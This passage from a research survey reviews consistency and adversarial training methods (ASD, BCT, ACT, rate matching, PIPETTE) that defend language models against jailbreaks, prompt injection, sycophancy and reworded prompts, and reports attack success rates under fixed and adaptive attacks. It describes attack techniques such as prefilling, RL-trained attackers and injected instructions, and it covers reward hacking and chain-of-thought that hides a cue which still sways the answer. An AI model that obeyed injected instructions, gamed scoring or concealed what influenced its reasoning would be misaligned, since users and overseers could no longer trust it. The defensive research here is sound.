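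Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) gives a model feedback on its own answers. A "student" receives the attacked request and writes an answer. A "teacher", a frozen copy of the same model, receives the clean request, sometimes with an added instruction to refuse. At each position in the student's answer, training compares the two models' probabilities for the next token and minimises KL(p ‖ q), where p is the student's distribution and q is the teacher's. Suppose that partway through a harmful answer, the student has a 90% probability of continuing and a 10% probability of switching to a refusal, while the teacher has 20% and 80%. The loss is 0.9 log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.8) = 1.15, and reducing it makes the student more likely to refuse. This is a consistency loss applied at every step of an answer. A similar loss on harmless prompts keeps ordinary behaviour close to the original model's.

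Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that from any given opening, the student's and teacher's probabilities of eventually refusing differ by at most √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence between their complete continuations. If K is 0.02 and the teacher would refuse 90% of the time, the student must refuse at least 80% of the time. If K is 2, the bound is 1, which is true of any two probabilities. The bound is also useful only if the teacher recovers. The training loss averages over positions and skips answers that the judge considers harmless, so a low loss doesn't ensure a small K for every opening.

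ASD also loses the main computational advantage of continuous training. It attacks the current model with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, best-of-N and inpainting, evaluates about 228,000 attempts, trains on the successes and repeats the cycle five times for Qwen and seven for Llama. The table gives attack success rates on the same 100 requests that Hu and colleagues used. The last column gives the share of 250 safe XSTest prompts that each model answered. These prompts look harmful at first glance.

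| Model and training | PAIR | Any attack | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92% | 100% | 84.0% |
| DAT | 35% | 44% | 50.0% |
| ASD | 3% | 14% | 31.2% |
| DAT, then ASD | 0% | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 70% | 100% | 80.0% |
| DAT | 38% | 47% | 42.4% |
| ASD | 0% | 8% | 44.0% |

DAT looks much weaker here than in its own paper, where PAIR succeeded on 8% of requests for Llama and none for Qwen. Akhondzadeh and colleagues note that their overall advantage depends on how they ran PAIR. ASD's training also included PAIR and the other main attacks, though on different requests, while DAT's included only inpainting. The table therefore shows that ASD protects well against the kinds of attack used in its training, but not that it would protect better than DAT against new ones.

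The test with unsafe openings supports the idea of recovery more directly. On Qwen, ASD produced more refusals or harmless changes of subject than DAT at every length of forced opening tested, though the gap narrowed as the opening grew longer. Its refusals were also more varied. Over 100,000 answers to harmful requests, the DAT model gave the same reply 99.7% of the time, while nearly all of the ASD model's answers differed from one another.

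The refusals were varied but not always appropriate. When asked how to end a Python process, the ASD model called the request inappropriate and then gave the commands anyway. It was also much more likely than the original model to refuse harmless prompts that use words such as "kill" in another sense, which suggests it was reacting partly to the words themselves.

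## Training generative models to answer altered prompts the same way

Some methods pair a clean prompt with an altered version, such as the same question with a misleading hint added, and train the model to respond to the altered prompt as it did to the clean one. Unlike continuous adversarial training, these methods don't search for the most damaging embeddings. They resemble stability training, but use altered prompts instead of random noise.

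Most of this work deals with jailbreaks and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In both cases, the model often responds well to the unaltered prompt, so that response can serve as the training target for the altered one.

### Copying the model's clean answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the output-level version, known as BCT. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo multiple-choice questions and saved its reasoning and answers. They then added a remark in which the user suggests one of the options, and fine-tuned the model to give the saved response anyway. The loss is

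−log p(y | x′),

where x′ is the altered prompt and y is a response that the original model p₀ gave to the clean prompt x.

This is a consistency loss over whole answers, though it looks like ordinary fine-tuning. As in stability training, the loss on average equals a KL divergence, here KL(p₀(· | x) ‖ p(· | x′)), plus an entropy term. But p₀ never changes, so the entropy is constant and training reduces only the KL divergence.

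Chua and colleagues chose the user's suggested option at random, so it was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested.

They measured how much more often the model picked a particular wrong option when the prompt pointed to it. For suggestions like those in training, BCT cut this difference from 23 percentage points to 3. In a control model fine-tuned on its own answers to clean questions, the difference was 16 points. Across eight other kinds of misleading cue, the average difference fell from 43 points to 27 with BCT and to 38 in the control. Around a third of BCT's improvement on these cues therefore came from training on the model's own answers, without any altered prompts.

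BCT barely changed the model's tendency to switch its choice when two options swapped places. Chua and colleagues suggest this bias is harder to remove because the prompt contains no added text to ignore.

### Matching activations

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared BCT with their own method, activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model's internal activations to match between the original and altered prompts. ACT uses activations from the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer takes as input and adds to.

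They first tested whether matching activations would reduce sycophancy. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on a clean question and recorded its activations at every layer and prompt position. Then they ran it on the same question with a misleading hint and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones. They didn't overwrite any activations while the model wrote its answer. This technique, called activation patching, raised the share of questions on which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Overwriting a single layer raised it to only 65%.

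Patching needs the clean prompt, which a deployed model doesn't have. ACT instead trains the model to produce the clean activations itself, by minimising the average over layers ℓ and token positions t of

‖h(x′; θ) − sg(h(x; θ₀))‖²,

where h is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t, θ stands for the current weights and θ₀ for the weights before training. The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat the clean activations as constants. Suppose the clean activations are (1, 2) and the altered ones are (3, 2), so the squared distance is 4. Training can reduce it only by moving the 3 towards the 1. If both sides could move, the model could also shift its clean activations towards the altered ones, and so spread the behaviour that the training is meant to remove.

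The two prompts differ in length, so ACT compares only their shared ending. If a hint comes before the question, the shared ending includes the whole question. The question's activations still differ between the two prompts because each token's activations also depend on the tokens before it. If the altered text comes last, the prompts may share only the markers that end the user's message. Irpan and colleagues also tried training on all positions, but it was unstable.

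### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

The largest model they trained was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its step-by-step thinking turned off. For sycophancy, they added wrong suggestions to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and used the unaltered questions to check that the model stayed accurate. For jailbreaks, they disguised harmful requests from HarmBench with techniques such as role-play, and kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean request but answered the disguised one. This left 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on the model.

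They also tried two alternatives, preference training that rewarded the model's answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the altered one, and ordinary fine-tuning on answers from an older model. With each method, they trained separate models for sycophancy and jailbreaks. Each of the last two columns in the table is an average over two tests.

| Training | Sycophancy avoided | MMLU accuracy | Jailbreak success | Harmless requests answered |
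|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.0% | 90.3% | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Preference training | 73.0% | 89.6% | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| Older model's answers | 81.4% | 66.4% | 12.6% | 85.1% |

BCT worked much better against jailbreaks than ACT, the other consistency method. On ClearHarm, one of the two jailbreak tests, BCT cut the attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. But the BCT model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in two other tests. Those tests had only 86 and 105 prompts, chosen because they look dangerous, so the refusal figures are imprecise and a poor guide to everyday use.

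Irpan and colleagues reply that they deliberately tested each method in isolation. Developers normally add examples of suspicious-looking prompts that the model should answer, and the researchers expect this to fix the excess refusals. They also chose the training settings by a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and some other BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

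Gemini had little room to improve on sycophancy, and ACT's gain of 0.7 points is within the margin of error. The effect was clearer on the open model Gemma 3 27B, which avoided sycophancy 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT. Its MMLU accuracy rose slightly after each method.

BCT and ACT seem to change a model differently. On a smaller Gemma model, BCT moved the activations for clean and altered prompts further apart, while ACT hardly reduced BCT's loss. Combining the two methods on Gemini gave nearly the same jailbreak results as BCT alone, perhaps because the ACT loss had too little weight to matter. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that they wrongly expected ACT either to fail in training or to work much better than BCT.

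### Stale training data

"Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks" argues for consistency training on the practical ground that fine-tuning data goes out of date. The developer may change the model's rules after the example answers are written (specification staleness), or the answers may come from a weaker model (capability staleness). With bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the current model writes its own targets, so a developer who changes the rules doesn't have to rewrite the jailbreak and sycophancy data.

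The benefit for changed rules follows from the design, and Irpan and colleagues didn't test it separately. They did test capability staleness, the loss of ability from training on an older model's answers, and the results were mixed. For sycophancy, the older answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and training on them cut Gemini's MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. For jailbreaks, they came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation older. The model trained on those answers stopped fewer jailbreaks than BCT but answered more of the harmless requests, and its MMLU accuracy was only half a point lower. Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash may not have been outdated enough to do harm. If so, fresh answers matter mainly when the older ones come from a much weaker model.

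### Other places to enforce agreement

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah et al., 2026) applies the idea to the two parts of a transformer layer. The attention part determines how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the feed-forward part, or MLP, then processes each token separately. The paper's AttCT method penalizes differences in attention weights between the clean and altered prompts, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. Its MLPCT method penalizes differences in the direction of the MLP's activations.

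On average across five models, misleading hints kept 78% of their original influence after BCT, 19% after MLPCT, 4% after ACT and 2% after AttCT. But on a different sycophancy test, the four methods only reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 90% to between 78% and 84%.

BCT also failed to reduce jailbreaks as it had in earlier work. The average attack success rate on ClearHarm was 35% before training, 36% after BCT and 27% after AttCT. But for one model, Qwen3-4B, AttCT raised the rate from 6% to 27%. BCT's poor result may be partly due to a lack of data, since only 65 to 175 harmful requests per model passed a filter like the one Irpan and colleagues used.

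Matching activations on the prompt can't defend against prefilling attacks, in which the attacker's words come after the prompt. Later tokens don't affect a language model's activations on earlier ones, so the prompt's activations are the same with or without the attack, and there is nothing to match. BCT trains the answer itself, and it eliminated the extra compliance that prefilling had caused. BCT was also the only method that helped when users repeatedly rejected a model's answers, which tends to make Gemma 3 27B write increasingly distressed replies. On math puzzles, BCT lowered the model's average frustration score from 4.5 out of 10 to 0.5, while all three activation-based methods made the problem worse.

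Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend matching activations when extra text surrounds an otherwise unchanged request, and training on outputs when the failure develops as the model writes its answer.

### Reasoning models under adaptive attack

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. BCT has to train on that whole text, while ACT can train on the few tokens just before it. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared the two methods on five such models, using about 100 jailbreak pairs for each. A jailbreak that rewords the whole request shares no text with the clean version, so ACT typically matched only about six formatting tokens.

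They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. The attacker had 40 attempts at each harmful request and was given the model's earlier replies when it revised an attempt. The table gives the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Original | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% |
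| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% |

This reverses the ranking that Irpan and colleagues found on models that weren't reasoning step by step. ACT had the advantage here, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by 3 to 8 points, compared with at most 2.4 for BCT.

To find out why ACT was more robust, Shah and colleagues replaced each defended model's chain of thought with one in which the original model had decided to comply. ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, whereas most BCT models followed the supplied reasoning. BCT seems to have taught models to refuse after cautious reasoning, while ACT produces the refusal before the reasoning starts.

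Further evidence comes from the average change that ACT made to the activations. Adding this change to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting the change from the ACT version made it comply with them. The effect was less clear on three of the other four models.

The same study tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is meant to treat as data. The clean prompt contains the data without the hidden instructions. Shah and colleagues compared four defences on Qwen3-8B, using fixed attacks from AlpacaFarm, one of their three test sets. The attack success rate was 63.6% without a defence, 0.7% with ACT and 2.5% with BCT. It was 56.5% with SecAlign, which uses preference training, and 50.2% with PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find and remove the injected text.

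The comparison disadvantages both SecAlign, whose developers had left reasoning models for future work, and PromptArmor, which works better with a stronger detector than Qwen3-8B. Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. Given eight attempts per example, they got through ACT on 37% to 96% of examples, depending on the model, and through BCT on 43% to 98%. Shah and colleagues didn't test attacks that use the defended model's gradients, although such attacks are standard in work on images.

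### Agreement across ordinary rewordings

Users also phrase the same question in different ways, and no phrasing is obviously the clean one. In *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025), the model answers 4 to 15 phrasings of each question. If more than half of the answers agree, the majority answer becomes the training label for every phrasing. Otherwise, training skips the question. A second loss takes the phrasings for which the model gave the majority answer most confidently, and pulls its predictions for the remaining phrasings towards their average prediction.

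Agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen phrasings get the same answer. If seven of ten phrasings give one answer and three give another, that chance is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9) = 53%. Across 11 classification datasets, the method raised the average agreement of Qwen2.5-3B by 11.6 points and its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by 8.9 points. Training without the second loss gave similar gains of 11.7 and 8.4 points, so the vote accounted for most of the improvement. An older method, which pulls the predictions for all phrasings towards their average without a vote, lowered agreement by 0.4 points.

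When correct labels are available, a model can train directly on noisy wording. Hejabi and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Qiang and colleagues that applies the label loss to both the clean text and a version altered with synonyms, paraphrases or similar-sounding words, and also penalizes differences between the two predictions. The method recovered much of the performance lost to noisy wording.

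Fu and Barez (2025) also describe Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, which searches for perturbations to the model's hidden states that make its answers worse. It resembles latent adversarial training but aims for stable answers to ordinary questions. A constraint on the perturbation is meant to preserve the prompt's meaning, so that it acts like a paraphrase without anyone having to write one. The method improved the win rate on the worst phrasing by about 0.5% to 4%. The search can find weaknesses that a fixed list of rewordings would miss, although, as with perturbed embeddings, these may not correspond to any text a user could write.

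### When the consistent answer is wrong

Voting helps if the model is usually right and does harm if it is usually wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and 11 phrasings, and the model has a 60% chance of answering each phrasing correctly, independently of the others. The majority is then right 75% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 25% of the time, and when it is wrong, training would teach the model to give the wrong answer even to phrasings it had answered correctly.

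Hejabi and colleagues, for example, tested their method on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The original model had an agreement of 85% but an F1 score of only 11.5. Training raised agreement to 87% and lowered the F1 score to 10.0. They acknowledge that the majority answer may be wrong, especially on small or unbalanced datasets, and suggest adding some labeled data where available.

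BCT and ACT carry a corresponding risk when the model already misbehaves on clean prompts. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this by fine-tuning open models to have a particular fault before applying consistency training. The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often the fault appeared, over 20 runs each.

| Fault before training | ACT | BCT |
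|---|---|---|
| Exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a misleading pattern in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training greatly reduced the first two faults, but it made sycophancy worse. Sycophancy did not fall in 18 of the 20 runs with ACT and 13 of the 20 with BCT, though the BCT result could be chance. Africa and Mani suggest that training removes faults that vary with the prompt and strengthens those that stay the same. As evidence, they compared the training answers that a smaller and a larger Llama model gave to the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for loophole-seeking as for sycophancy, where they followed a fixed pattern of praise.

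These results don't contradict the improvements that Irpan and colleagues reported, because their models usually gave good answers to clean prompts. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too. The risk of increasing sycophancy also seems to depend on earlier training. Across the consistency methods Africa and Mani tried on Llama 3.1, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in models without instruction training and hardly changed in models with it.

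Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only prompts on which the model had originally behaved safely. This filter is practical for refusals, which a judge can easily recognise, but it is harder to apply to factual questions, because someone would need to know the right answers. Avoiding the need for such labels is one of the main attractions of consistency training.

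### Which details should a model ignore?

Developers also have to decide which changes to a prompt are irrelevant. If a user asks which antibiotic treats an infection, adding "I think it's amoxicillin" shouldn't affect the answer, but adding "I'm allergic to penicillin" should. Both are personal remarks, so a model trained to ignore the first might also learn to ignore the second.

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to supply the clean prompts and the ways of altering them, and that the model might learn to ignore too much. They found little sign of the second problem in their tests of knowledge and instruction-following, but say the tests were not exhaustive.

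Gautam and colleagues found clearer examples. In one experiment, the prompt contained facts about a notorious person's life, which can lead a model to adopt that person's identity and views. MLPCT stopped this but also made the model worse at using biographical facts about harmless people. BCT avoided that side effect. In another experiment, they used BCT to keep Gemma calm when users rejected its answers. The jailbreak success rate then rose from 49% to 87%, apparently because the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, even when it should have refused.

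A model can also learn to stop mentioning a cue that still influences it. BCT's target answers come from prompts without the cue, so they never mention it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that when a hint switched the model to the wrong answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint much less often after BCT. This makes the reasoning more likely to mislead anyone who reads it to find out what influenced the answer.

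They propose training only the behaviour that should stay the same. The model answers both versions of a question many times, and reinforcement learning moves the rate of hint-following on the altered version, p, towards the rate on the clean one, p₀. Each answer to the altered version earns the reward

−(p − p₀)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the answer follows the hint and 0 if it doesn't. If the model picks the hinted option 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without it, an answer that follows the hint earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14. The reward depends only on the final choice, so the model remains free to discuss the hint in its reasoning.

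BCT reduced hint-following more than rate matching did on the kind of hint used in training. On five other kinds, the two methods did equally well with Llama 3.1 8B, but only rate matching lowered average hint-following with GPT-OSS-20B. Rate matching largely preserved mentions of the hint, except with GPT-OSS-20B on the trained kind. It used only 64 questions to BCT's 2,048, but the model had to write 128 answers to each version of a question, or 16,384 in all. The method can also work without a clean prompt, by pulling the rates for several versions towards their average, although Imran and colleagues didn't test this. The average could then be wrong, as a majority vote can be.

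## Whether protection extends to perturbations not used in training

Mądry and colleagues claimed protection only against perturbations in the set they searched. Language models also need protection against perturbations outside the set used in training. Training on perturbed embeddings has to protect against changed words, and training on a sample of jailbreaks or paraphrases has to protect against ones that nobody collected. An attacker who can study the trained model will look for attacks that the training didn't cover.

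### From embeddings to words

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, trained several versions of BERT to classify film reviews, then attacked each by replacing words. Three versions learned from texts in which an attack had swapped words. Two others learned from embeddings perturbed by three steps of PGD, with either a label loss or a consistency loss. Another learned from back-translations, which reword a text by machine-translating it into another language and back, without trying to fool the model. The table gives attack success rates on IMDB, so lower is better.

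| Training | A2T | TextFooler | BAE | PSO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.5% | 80.6% | 68.8% | 46.4% | 63.8% |
| A2T swaps, synonyms | 51.1% | 86.5% | 65.0% | 35.3% | 59.5% |
| A2T swaps, masked language model | 43.7% | 65.3% | 52.5% | 35.4% | 49.2% |
| BERT-Attack swaps | 49.4% | 72.8% | 57.9% | 30.2% | 52.6% |
| Back-translation | 36.4% | 45.9% | 41.4% | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Embeddings, label loss | 43.0% | 94.7% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
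| Embeddings, consistency loss | 56.9% | 91.5% | 66.5% | 70.8% | 71.4% |

On average, word-level training made BERT harder to fool. Embedding training made it easier to fool overall, but helped slightly on short review snippets. On those snippets, attacks succeeded an average of 62.0% of the time against ordinary BERT, 60.5% and 61.5% against BERT trained with the two embedding methods, and 56% to 57% against BERT trained with the word-level methods.

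Embedding training with the label loss raised accuracy on clean text, from 93.5% to 93.8% on IMDB and from 91.2% to 92.1% on Yelp reviews, which none of the models had trained on. All three word-level methods lowered accuracy on both datasets. Altinisik and colleagues therefore recommend word-level training for robustness and embedding training for generalisation.

Embedding training may have protected so poorly because it made the model's gradients unreliable for finding damaging word swaps, which would be a form of gradient masking. Embedding training with the label loss cut the success rate of A2T, the only one of the four attacks that uses gradients, from 59.5% to 43.0%, but raised TextFooler's from 80.6% to 94.7%. A model that had become less sensitive to word swaps should resist both attacks.

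Back-translation gave the best protection on IMDB, although it involves no search for harmful changes. Altinisik and colleagues think this is because long reviews can be reworded in many ways. Their results therefore support training on changed text, but not necessarily on the most damaging changes.

In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) had reached almost the opposite conclusion about embeddings. They compared eleven defences for BERT, including FreeLB++, their version of FreeLB with no limit on perturbation size. The next table gives accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts. SAFER, another of the defences, classifies many copies of a text with random synonym swaps and averages the results.

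| Training | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Attacked texts added | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | 28.7% | 42.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 32.7% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| FreeLB | 31.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
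| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ did best in three of the four columns. It also raised clean accuracy from 94.5% to 95.1% on AG News and from 92.1% to 93.2% on IMDB.

The perturbation budget explains part of the disagreement. Altinisik and colleagues limited the perturbation to a Euclidean norm of 0.003. When Li and colleagues trained with PGD on AG News, accuracy under TextFooler was 21.8% with a budget of 0.01, 43.6% with 0.1 and 45.2% with 1. Ordinary BERT scored 19.1%, so the smallest budget gave almost no protection. A tiny perturbation probably doesn't move a word's embedding close to a synonym's, so the model never trains on anything like a synonym swap. Fu and Wang's theoretical bound for a much simpler model also improves as the embedding budget grows.

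The budget can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary FreeLB uses a small one and still raised accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB from 10.3% to 29.4%. The attacks also differed. Li and colleagues let an attack change at most 10% of the words in an IMDB review and 30% in a news article, with at most 50 candidate synonyms per word. A model might resist a few swaps but fail when an attack can change any number of words. Even under these limits, though, TextFooler fooled ordinary BERT in 88.8% of attempts on IMDB, compared with 80.6% in Altinisik and colleagues' tests.

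Differences between the models are a less likely cause. Altinisik and colleagues call theirs a small BERT, but it classified 93.5% of clean IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.1% for Li and colleagues' model.

The two studies also differed in what the defender knew. Li and colleagues gave attackers and defenders different synonym lists, which puts methods that train on synonyms at a disadvantage. When the defender could use the attacker's list, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. Methods that perturb embeddings don't use a synonym list, so they aren't affected when the defender doesn't know the attacker's synonyms.

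Altinisik and colleagues, by contrast, used A2T in both training and testing, and they attribute the success of word-level training to being able to use the same attack in both. But this doesn't explain their results well, because on IMDB, training on A2T's synonym swaps protected against A2T less than embedding training with the label loss did.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that training on perturbed embeddings gave modest protection against changed words, but much less than training on changed words did. They studied retrievers, which find passages relevant to a search query; rerankers, which put those passages in order; and reward models, which rate chatbot answers. Training with one PGD step on the embeddings raised the average number of HotFlip token swaps needed to fool a reranker from 62 to 76,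 and a reward model from 94 to 123. Training on HotFlip swaps instead raised these averages to 178 and 258.

### From one kind of text change to another

A model that resists swapped tokens may still fail when someone inserts a sentence. Scoring models are convenient for testing this because an attack has clearly succeeded if an irrelevant passage outscores a relevant one, and nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful.

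Tamber and colleagues trained separate models on five kinds of perturbation: HotFlip swaps, perturbed embeddings, simple edits (such as typing errors and repeated words), paraphrases written by a language model, and inserted content. The inserted content was either an unrelated sentence or, for retrievers and rerankers, the search query. For most perturbations, training penalized the model if the altered text scored higher than the original, but for paraphrases it penalized any difference in score.

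The table gives results for the reranker. The first two columns show the average number of swaps needed to move an irrelevant passage to the top, with failed attacks counted as 512 swaps. The last two show how often inserted content succeeded. Inserting an unrelated sentence counts as a success if it raises a relevant passage's score at all.

| Training | HotFlip swaps needed | Language-model swaps needed | Sentence insertion | Query insertion |
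|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 3.1% |
| Simple edits | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.1% |
| HotFlip swaps | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 3.0% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 3.3% |
| Paraphrases | 55 | 88 | 21.1% | 2.6% |
| Inserted content | 52 | 83 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| All except paraphrases | 151 | 116 | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Training on HotFlip swaps or perturbed embeddings barely changed how often inserted content fooled the reranker. Training on inserted content reduced that rate to nearly zero but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with swaps. Training on simple edits protected against both kinds of swap but not against inserted content.

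The pattern varied by model. For the reward model, training on inserted content raised the number of HotFlip swaps needed from 94 to 142, a larger increase than perturbing embeddings produced. For the retriever, stronger embedding perturbations were associated with fewer successful sentence insertions. Protection can therefore extend to kinds of perturbation not used in training, but developers can't assume that it will.

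Paraphrases helped so little that Tamber and colleagues left them out of the combined training. This seems to conflict with the success of back-translation on IMDB, since both methods reword a text without trying to fool the model. But Altinisik and colleagues used the reworded texts as extra labeled examples, whereas Tamber and colleagues used paraphrases only to make scores agree. Tamber and colleagues' attacks also had a much larger budget, which may have overwhelmed a modest benefit.

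Combined training gave the broadest protection, largely because it included most of the attacks in the test. It did not include language-model swaps, and the improvement against them was smaller, from 88 swaps to 116. With up to 512 rounds of edits, HotFlip still fooled the combined reranker 94.5% of the time, compared with 97.9% for the ordinary one.

Collecting more examples of the same kind may not broaden protection either. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) describes a November 2026 study of AI agents in which researchers ran two automated attack tools against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working prompt injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

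The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three attacks not used in training. Under the most successful of these attacks, the copy trained on the larger collection followed the injected instructions in 47.5% of 40 tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

This difference, 19 tasks to 11, is weak evidence. If the two copies were equally vulnerable and the tasks were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The researchers also chose tasks on which simple attacks had already fooled the unprotected model, so the percentages overstate how often an agent would fail in general use. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried.

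The researchers attribute the gap partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a technique that works, it tends to reuse that technique on other tasks with different wording. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. By the researchers' own measure, both collections added little that was new after the early part of the search.

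The comparison suggests that the number of attacks is a poor measure of what a model has learned to resist, as does the benefit of varied, effective prompts in Distributional Adversarial Training. The comparison doesn't show that extra attacks do harm, because the two collections came from different tools and differed in more than size.

The researchers' system, PIPETTE, groups successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Against the trained agent, existing injection attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on AgentDojo, a set of everyday tasks for agents. PIPETTE changes both the attacks and how the agent learns from them, so the greater variety of attacks may not explain all of this protection.

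### From fixed attacks to attackers who adapt

A defence can also look strong because the attack doesn't suit it, as happened with logit pairing on images. Li and colleagues found a text example in SAFER, which can combine its altered copies by averaging their scores or by majority vote. Accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 31.8% with averaging and 78.6% with voting.

With a majority vote, confidence often stays near 100% until the prediction flips, so TextFooler has no fall in confidence to guide its word swaps. Li and colleagues think this explains the higher score, and they recommend averaging for comparing defences.

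Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences for language models, choosing and tuning an attack for each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three of the defences train the model on examples of attacks or harmful requests:

- Meta SecAlign protects agents against prompt injection. The attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2% with fixed attacks and 96% with adaptive ones.
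- Circuit Breakers protects against jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests.
- StruQ protects against prompt injection. The adaptive attack succeeded in every case tested.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks a lot of computation, because they don't consider a model secure if a day on a cluster of graphics processors can break it. Even so, people did better than an automated search in a selected set of scenarios. The search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded in every scenario.

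They conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't generalise. In their view, meaningful robustness has come only from training that searches for new perturbations as the model changes, and it extends only to the kinds of perturbation searched for. This is essentially Mądry and colleagues' position applied to language models.

There is good evidence that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't protect against new ones, but the evidence that a continuing search works comes from images. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested don't include CAT or any other form of continuous adversarial training. The closest is Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector trained with a min-max objective, which they bypassed in every case. Its training search may have missed a whole kind of attack, which is more likely with language than with images when pixel changes have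 a fixed limit.

Tests with fixed attacks can also rank two defences in the wrong order. Shah and colleagues tested two kinds of consistency training against prompt injection on the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B: BCT, which trains the model's outputs, and ACT, which trains its activations. BCT did better against fixed attacks, which succeeded 4.4% of the time against BCT and 29.6% against ACT on one set of classification tasks. The researchers then trained a separate attacker against each defended model, using a different set of tasks, and these attackers succeeded on 57.4% of examples with BCT and 37.0% with ACT. On Gemma-4-E4B, both methods reduced the success of fixed attacks almost to zero, but neither withstood an attacker trained against the defended model.

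PIPETTE lost less of its protection. Zorz reports that attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. This is far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached against Meta SecAlign, but the attacks, models and tasks differed, and the 10% represents only four tasks.

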